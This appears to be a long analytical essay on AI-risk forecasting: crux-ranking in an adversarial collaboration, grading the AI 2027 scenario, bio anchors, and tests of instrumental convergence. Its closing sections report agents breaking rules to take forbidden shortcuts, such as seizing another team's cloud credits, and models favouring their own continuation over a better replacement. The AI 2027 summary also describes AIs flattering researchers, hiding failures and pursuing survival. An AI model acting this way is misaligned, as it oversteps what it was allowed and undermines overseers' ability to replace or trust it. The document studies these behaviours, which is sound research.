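Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising 33 into questions and asked everyone for a quick forecast on each, taking about ten minutes. They then asked for more careful forecasts on four.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is the improvement in log score that a person should expect from learning the answer. A shocking event that will almost certainly not happen is a poor crux by this measure, and so is a likely event that would change nobody's view.

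Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary participant, Alice. She gives AI-caused catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happens her estimate will rise to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers, because her two possible future beliefs must average out to her present one:

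(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

Now suppose her probability moves from *p* to *q*. If *q* is the better-informed estimate, her expected gain in log score is

*q* × log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This comes to 0.0265 bits for the move from 20% to 28%, and 0.0088 bits for the move from 20% to 15.7%. Weighting each by its chance gives the value of the question:

0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0088 = 0.015 bits

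The number means little until one compares it with the most that Alice could learn. If an infallible oracle told her whether AI will cause a catastrophe, she would gain 0.72 bits on average. The question is therefore worth about 2% of the oracle. That sounds feeble, but it is about as good as the questions that the concerned group ranked highest. (Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which changes the units but not the percentage.)

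Many questions had no value because their answers would not change a participant's forecast. In the data published as *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic whom the institute calls Eve gives catastrophe a 3% chance. She sees a 15% chance both that AI will play a large part in the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and that some cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people. If both happened, her forecast would still be 3%. Six questions had no value for the median person on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

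The question about progress in mathematics was nearly as uninformative. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance to AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. The median sceptic had also said in advance that a success would leave their estimate of the risk at about 0.1%, so solving such problems would not win them over.

Each side found questions about the views of people like themselves most informative. For the sceptics, the best question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median sceptic did not care what those five came to think. One explained that "They seem to think very differently to me".

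This need not be tribal, because if someone whose judgment you trust changes their mind by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But it means each group would discount a change of mind in the other, which makes it harder for a field to notice that its framing is outdated if outsiders notice first.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The answer to a question can inform both sides without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used another measure, the value of discrimination, to estimate how much less two people would disagree after learning the answer. They calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

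The winning question, on dangerous capabilities, was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The forecasts for the median pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, were as follows.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
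|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the probability of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. The organisers took the geometric mean of the two odds, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, roughly one point less than the current gap. On the study's logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, the source of the often-quoted 5%.

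A yes would move Yael and Blake further apart in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They are still expected to converge, because the dangerous capabilities will probably not appear, and Yael would then become a little less worried. Other sceptics would react to a yes more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic, who gave a yes only a 1% chance, would go from 0.1% to 1%, so this adds little to the average.

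Such figures tend to be small because nobody can coherently expect their own belief to move in a particular direction. If Yael thought that the answer would, on average, lower the estimate of 22.9%, Yael should lower it today. With Yael's own 31.5% as the weight, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The one-point improvement appears only because the compromise weight of 22.2% is lower than Yael's.

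A question can close a large gap only if two people agree about what each answer would mean and disagree strongly about which answer is coming. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but the first thinks such growth is 1% likely and the second thinks it is 44% likely. Learning the answer would remove 99% of their disagreement. This is close to Sabien's ideal of a double crux, in which the two people already share the if-then statements.

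The participants disagreed even about economic growth. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. Despite this gap, learning whether such growth would happen would widen the disagreement for most pairs of participants, because they differed on what it would imply. Ten people thought it would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it a sign of less, and four thought it made no difference. Those who found it reassuring reasoned that an AI that had made everyone rich was evidently under some control. Christiano also defined a slow takeoff in terms of growth, so people who came to agree on takeoff speed might remain as divided about the danger as before.

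A sceptic who starts at 0.1% also can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole estimate. A question about 2030 doesn't cover the 70 years after it. The participants may also have missed the best questions, so the institute has invited readers to propose better ones.

The wording of a question creates another difficulty, because the two sides may imagine different events. On hearing that an AI "evaded deactivation", a concerned participant may picture one that resists a government, while a sceptic may picture a model that met the criteria on a technicality. One sceptic pointed out that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely", and that this would prompt people to improve their safeguards. Several concerned participants also thought a yes would be partly good news, because it would show that the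 tests worked. The two sides might react identically to the same event and still answer the question differently.

### What they agreed on over longer periods

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a much longer time. The two sides agreed more in the resulting survey than anywhere else in the study. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

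They also gave similar chances to something going badly wrong in the next thousand years. The bad outcomes in the survey were human extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
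| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force that shapes the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". When the organisers asked why displacement would come so long after powerful AI arrived, sceptics said that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy the technology. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that society would decide this was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

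The agreement is real but easy to overstate, because it depends on grouping extinction with much milder disasters and people have even less basis for a forecast about the year 3000 than for one about 2100. The two sides also disagreed widely about disasters short of extinction this century, so their dispute was not just about whether a few people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

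The remaining disagreement seemed to be about evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both sides thought extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

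One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group might rely on theory simply because they had to argue against historical precedent. Another thought this was probably right, but wrote that if an argument fails to move intelligent people chosen for their record of good predictions, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. He also suspected that AI safety researchers are biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The later scoring somewhat weakens his point about good predictors, because superforecasters as a group were considerably worse than experts at predicting AI. But it doesn't make the experts' estimates of risk more credible, since accuracy and worry turned out to be unrelated.

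### How well people predict their own changes of mind

The ranking depends on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and there is some evidence that they don't. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would change their estimates very little. Within weeks, three of them had lowered their estimates, one by half, because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

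Another example concerns "warning shots", defined as two AI-caused disasters, the first with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage and the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. After ten minutes of thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's initial estimate of the risk. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

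With only 11 people on each side, chance also affects the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by drawing thousands of imaginary groups from the real participants and seeing how often the order changed. The concerned group's top few questions kept their ranks, but most of the sceptics' ranking was noise. The 5% figure is imprecise, but it suggests that no single question they tried would settle much.

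Still, the study recorded what its 22 participants said they would believe under each of dozens of outcomes, and the dispute over value specification had no such record. In 2030 anyone can compare these statements with what the participants believe then. If a sceptic said that an outcome would raise their estimate to 1%, but their estimate stays at 0.1% after it happens, the mismatch will be hard to explain as a misreading of their earlier views.

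### Collaborations that end in an experiment

Kahneman had a more decisive method in mind, in which the two sides run a test and see the result. In 2003 he wrote that such projects would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product". But in a 2022 lecture on the method, he said that, to a first approximation, people don't change their minds about anything important.

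The Cogitate Consortium ran one of the largest tests of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2025, to compare two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts are bound together, and it arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither collected the data. They recorded brain activity in 256 people, using three methods, while showing them pictures such as faces and letters for varying lengths of time.

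Both theories got some things right and failed on something important. Workspace theory implied a burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, but the researchers mostly did not find one. Integrated information theory implied that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, and they did not. The leading proponents kept their theories, arguing that the failed predictions did not undermine the core claims. The Duhem problem thus arose again, even though both sides had accepted the test beforehand. But the failures are now on record, and researchers with no stake in either theory can draw their own conclusions.

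Other collaborations have moved people a little more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology. Some said they had changed their views and others said they had not, but they rarely abandoned their original theory. More often, they learned the conditions under which each side's theory held. One team discovered that a choice in its own analysis had caused part of the conflict. Outsiders to a framing find this sort of error more easily than insiders do. Another scholar said that people rarely change their minds but do become a little more open-minded.

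These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and nobody who had started a collaboration and given up replied. Most of those who replied found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because the two sides had to agree on how to measure things before they began. Most also thought the research was better as a result. The AI forecasters similarly had to negotiate the wording of their questions, but by the end of May 2023 they could argue only about each other's opinions because they had no new data.

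## Grading a detailed scenario: AI 2027 against events

Nearly all of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will stay open until 2030. One way to get answers sooner is to write a scenario with a checkable event every few months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, attempts this. It includes dates and numbers throughout, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

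Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, summarized its plot in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, an AI safety podcast. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AIs that are good at AI research. By early 2027 they have nearly automated coding, and China steals the company's best model. Over the rest of that year, each generation of AI builds a better one, until AI surpasses the best people at every mental task. By then the AIs have goals of their own. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the companies keep racing and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, and its attempt to align its AIs turns out to have worked.

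The authors' nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, described its grading method in a footnote to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following it or going in a different direction entirely. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
4. Make the forecast for the remaining years faster or slower to match.

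### From a story to a number

The result of the third step is a pace multiplier. It is 1 if reality keeps up with the story and 0.5 if reality moves half as fast. The AI Futures Project lists its predictions and results in a spreadsheet, and the dates in its summary are enough for a rough version of one calculation. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, a leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months:

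pace = months in the story / months in reality = 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33

This figure is approximate. The dates are accurate only to the month, so the true ratio could be anywhere from just under 0.3 to just under 0.5. A company's valuation also jumps when investors buy shares, so one delayed sale could change the result greatly.

The fourth step is to adjust the takeoff dates for the slower pace. In AI 2027, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027, so it begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and end after 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project gives the same range, but then moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow.

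### The February 2026 grading

The figure of 65% comes from the first full grading, which covered the predictions for 2025. The grading sorted 15 numerical predictions into categories, averaged each category, and then averaged the results. Depending on the details, this gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The two figures differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it is fairly sure how much computing power companies will have and much less sure what they can do with it. That is a good reason, but it would be more convincing if the project had published the weights with the scenario.

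The AI 2027 team was surprised by how slowly scores rose on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But scores on a test rise more slowly as they approach its ceiling. According to Epoch AI, 5% to 10% of the problems are probably faulty, and all the models it has tested have together solved only 87% of them. It doubted that faulty problems explained why scores stopped near 80%, and could not say what did.

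Another result depended on which forecast the authors compared with reality. METR measures the length of coding tasks, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. This "time horizon" grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast that matched the story, taken from the authors' 2025 model, which put the scenario slightly behind reality. But the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error, and that put the scenario well ahead of reality. The first comparison is fairer to what the authors believed, but readers in 2025 had seen only the graph with the error.

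A forecast's starting point can also be wrong. AI 2027 estimated how much AI was speeding up research on AI software. The authors later decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high, partly because a trial by METR found that developers finished tasks more slowly with AI tools. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. Comparing the two suggested almost no progress, although they thought AI had become considerably more useful to programmers over the year.

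OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

A score of 65% is less of a miss than it sounds, because the authors had not expected to score 100%. They chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance) were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander advised readers to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives medians at publication of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. If AGI arrives in mid-2027 in the scenario and in the middle of each median year, Kokotajlo's median implied progress at about 0.7 times the scenario's pace, and Lifland's about 0.36 times. Actual progress in 2025 was close to the pace implied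 by Kokotajlo's median and much faster than that implied by Lifland's.

### Forecasts that moved later and then earlier

Even so, both men had pushed their forecasts back during 2025. The table shows their median dates for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in April 2026.

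| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years. Several newspapers reported a much longer delay because they compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median, the end of 2030, which is a gap of nearly four years.

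Pace multipliers only partly explain any of these changes. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median later after correcting errors in the team's model and seeing METR's trial. He moved it later again in November after early results from a new model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the shift back toward earlier dates. Time horizons had been growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgment about what the measurements mean rather than a result that followed from them.

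In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again. It put reality at 70% to 90% of the story's speed and used 75% for its forecast, which would bring an AI able to replace a company's programmers in mid-2027. The rise from 65% to 75% combines any change in the pace of progress with a change in which predictions were graded. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the miss on SWE-bench no longer counted, and it also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping them makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it makes the two figures hard to compare.

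Three months later the result was out of date. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

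Over 19 months, the authors moved away from their story's date and then most of the way back. The METR estimate that brought them back was very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He also thought people should have made a large part of this update months earlier, based on what AI companies were already reporting.

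### What other forecasters expected

A pace multiplier compares events with one group's scenario, so it doesn't show whether other people forecast better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though most of these had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. About half the questions concerned skills relevant to automating AI research, the central event in *AI 2027*.

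| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
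| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores on SWE-bench to 72% and FrontierMath to 24% while people were still answering.)

The respondents predicted benchmark results much better than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had given low odds to what happened. The respondents' main mistake was to expect roughly half the revenue that the three companies achieved. Part of this error came from the survey, whose starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated that even with a correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, the fastest growth that many respondents mentioned would have given only about $19 billion.

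Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much they matter. For example, Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ mainly on how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

*AI 2027* and the survey both overestimated how much the public would care about AI. As of August 2026, this was the biggest error in *AI 2027*, and the survey respondents had expected more than three times as much concern as there was. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. That could be right, but people who work on AI mostly meet others who are interested in it. Since both groups come from the same community, their shared mistake probably comes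 from something they all take for granted.

Although Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, came third in the survey, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. For 2026 she chose ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by December and a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. By mid-August AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, one of the easier tasks, and had arguably done mathematics worthy of a leading journal, one of the harder ones. Nobody had found a case of AI organising a wedding, another of the tasks. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

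AI progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted and faster than Cotra expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly all forecasters, himself included, had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly so.

Cotra did not think she should automatically move up her dates for more extreme developments, because she had chosen her milestones partly for being easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are easier for AI. Any dated scenario has the same problem, because its authors can grade only what they can measure.

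### The assumption that failed in bio anchors

Cotra had also built the best-known earlier model of when transformative AI would arrive, known as "bio anchors". In 2020, at Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI by comparing it with biological quantities. These included the computation a human brain performs while growing up and all the computation nervous systems performed over evolution. She then projected when someone could afford that much, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around 2050.

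In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computation each dollar would buy, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she was wrong about algorithms. She assumed they would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%.

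Because efficiency gains compound, this difference has a large effect. Suppose training a transformative AI needs a thousand times more computation than anyone can afford, and better algorithms have to close the whole gap. That takes ln 1000 / ln 1.3 ≈ 26 years if efficiency grows 30% a year, but ln 1000 / ln 3 ≈ 6 years if it grows 200% a year, which means tripling. In Cotra's model, cheaper hardware and larger budgets close part of the gap, so the growth rate affects her date less, but still enough to explain most of the error.

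Cotra's low figure came mainly from a study of how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By then this was an easy task and researchers had already found most of the savings, whereas progress on harder tasks is faster. Cotra had said that she was less certain about this part of the model than any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned at the time that the whole elaborate calculation might depend on one or two guesses, though he was thinking mostly of hardware prices and mentioned algorithms only as a second example.

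This error was easy to find because it concerned a number, which anyone can replace with a better one. The comparison with biology is much harder to check. Even with the right rate of algorithmic progress, a date from the model is only as reliable as the assumption that an AI becomes transformative once its training uses about as much computation as some process in nature.

The AI Futures Project has dropped the biological part but kept the idea of a threshold. It uses its current model to estimate how much "effective compute" (hardware and better algorithms combined) an AI would need to automate coding. The estimate is based on current AIs' time horizons, the speed-up they give programmers, and company revenue. Lifland and colleagues concede that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

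### What a pace multiplier takes for granted

A pace multiplier can only show whether events are ahead of or behind the scenario, not whether they are following a different course. The grading method does begin by checking whether events are departing from the scenario, but this check relies on judgment, and the method has no threshold for abandoning the scenario.

Some of the differences between AI 2027 and events concerned the path AI development took. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors found that the real lead among top American companies was between zero and two months. One reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since different ones were ahead at different things. The reader also noted that customers now get new coding models about a month after the developers do, while the story seemed to involve at least four months of secret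 progress.

A multiplier can't express these differences, which affect the plot more than any revenue figure does. The good ending depends on one company having a lead of a few months. Without that lead, the company would have to persuade its rivals to slow down too, and the story's central decision would no longer be its alone. The story also has the Chinese government bring the country's AI companies together in one project in mid-2026. That had not happened by August 2026, although Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted.

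Good progress in 2025 was only weak evidence for AI 2027 over rival views. The sceptics who later issued a joint statement with some of AI 2027's authors also expected AI to top most existing benchmarks. If the pace that the authors observed had a 60% chance under AI 2027's framing and a 50% chance under the sceptics' framing, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2. Someone evenly split between the two should then raise their confidence in AI 2027's framing to only about 55%.

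AI 2027's central assumption is that once AI can do AI research, superintelligence follows within about a year. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the evidence from METR does not bear on this. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they think progress will then stall on other things, such as collecting data in fields where nobody has it yet. METR studied how fast Anthropic was automating its own research, so anyone who expects a later stall has no new reason to change their mind. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

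Lifland and colleagues' response to their surprise in November shows how hard it is to test such an assumption using a model built on it. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. One of their responses was to keep the model but discard the simulated futures that did not match the estimate. In the remaining futures, an automated researcher arrived by about February 2027. This is a correct way to update *within* a model, but it can't lower anyone's confidence in the model itself, because every remaining future still obeys its assumptions. They also made simpler forecasts and looked for reasons why the model had failed, without reaching strong conclusions.

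### The alignment claims

None of the numerical results in the authors' February summary measured alignment. They discussed alignment only in their comments on the story's text, where they quoted several passages about OpenBrain's model.

The first describes training, in which a model learns to predict text and then to follow instructions, picking up a basic personality and "drives" such as wanting to understand its task clearly. The company also trains it on a written document of rules and goals. The authors commented that this was already true when they published and was an easy prediction. That is certainly true of the training methods, but the comment also covers the drives, and whether models have drives in the story's sense is disputed.

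In the second, OpenBrain's researchers wonder whether their model is really committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. This passage received no verdict, and neither did the claims that the model often tells researchers what they want to hear and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence of failure.

They did look for a counterexample to one prediction, that models in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario had limited the prediction to incidents that users did not deliberately provoke, and users had only partly provoked Grok's behaviour. They thought it unclear how far this incident should count and did not pursue the question.

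The story's most important claim about alignment is that in 2027 AIs will come to want, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources and survival. On the podcast Lifland recalled giving this outcome only 10% to 20%, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is likely to be wrong. If the authors gave it 15% and a sceptic gave it 2%, finding such goals would produce a likelihood ratio of 7.5 in the authors' favour. Finding different goals would produce a ratio of 0.85 / 0.98 ≈ 0.87, which is only slightly against them. The chance of the first result is enough reason to test the claim. But an AI with these goals could earn the same revenue and get the same benchmark scores as one without them, so grading the story's pace will not show which kind developers have built.

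## Testing what reinforcement learning makes models want

Researchers can test *AI 2027*'s guess about AIs' goals more directly by giving current models choices that they would make differently if they wanted resources and survival for their own sake. ("Want" here means a lasting disposition to bring something about, whether or not the model feels anything.) In 2026 several groups ran tests of this kind on the claim of instrumental convergence and the claim that RL produces models that seek reward. Both claims are older than today's language models.

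### Instrumental convergence and a gap in the argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the case for instrumental convergence in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. It has roughly four steps:

1. A capable AI has some goal and chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve it.
2. Some conditions help with almost any goal. An AI that someone has switched off can't pursue anything, and one with more money or computing power can usually achieve more.
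3. AIs with very different goals therefore share a reason to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing their goals.
4. They will tend to do these things unless their designers take particular care to prevent it.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent with a reason to seek power will not necessarily seek it. Power might help many agents achieve their goals even if few would pursue it, and fewer still would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

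Suppose an AI values curing a disease at 100 points, and seizing the world's laboratories would raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%. Seizing them gains it 0.3 × 100 = 30 points, so it will do so only if it counts the harm to people as less than 30 points. The argument therefore requires an AI that cares far too little about the harm, or one that values its goal so highly that nothing else matters. Thorstad expects some misalignment, since even an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but thinks nobody has shown that it will be this extreme. He also argues that mathematical proofs don't show this. The best known, by Alex Turner and colleagues, shows that in a certain class of models most reward functions favour keeping options open, which is far less extreme than taking over the world.

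Some of Thorstad's evidence comes from testing GPT-4o on a scenario imagined by Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked if it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. As in the dispute over value specification, a good answer is weak evidence of how a model will act. Watching a model that has tools and a job to finish is more informative.

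### What agents do when a shortcut would help

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. An agent whose team was running out of cloud credits, for example, could request an extension or take credits from another team. The researchers wrote eight versions of every job, varying conditions such as whether the rules allowed the shortcut, and ran each version three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software then checked what the agent had done.

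Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these (66.3%), and three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 (84.9%). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, but each had only 168 runs, so their true rates could be as high as about 2%. The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
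|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

(The counts other than 4 and 37 for the forbidden versions follow from the percentage-point differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.)

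The fall from 17 to 1 is the best evidence here for something like Omohundro's reasoning, because the only change was that the shortcut stopped being useful. Raising the stakes made no difference, which is not very surprising, because agents finished 98.9% of the jobs whose official route was open, so the shortcut could not help them much.

The 5.1% figure combines different situations. In 18 of the 86 runs the rules permitted the shortcut, and in 37 there was no legitimate way to finish the job. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2%) when the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open.

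These results support a modest version of the claim, that agents sometimes break rules to complete the task they were given. They provide little evidence about convergence, which concerns agents with different final goals of their own. In 74 of the 83 cases where an audit confirmed a shortcut, the agent tried the official route first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the rate from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18, whereas people in 2008 feared a drive that would not yield so easily.

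A defender of the stronger claim can reply that the jobs were short and left the agent with nothing worth protecting afterwards, whereas an AI with long-term plans has a much better reason to avoid being switched off. This is a fair reply, but it also implies that a high rate on these jobs would not have supported the stronger claim.

Another test produced much higher rates. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of an AI system already in use and of a slightly better replacement. Each model judged the same scores twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. Thirteen of the models reversed their recommendation more than 40% of the time, from keeping the current system in the first role to switching in the second.

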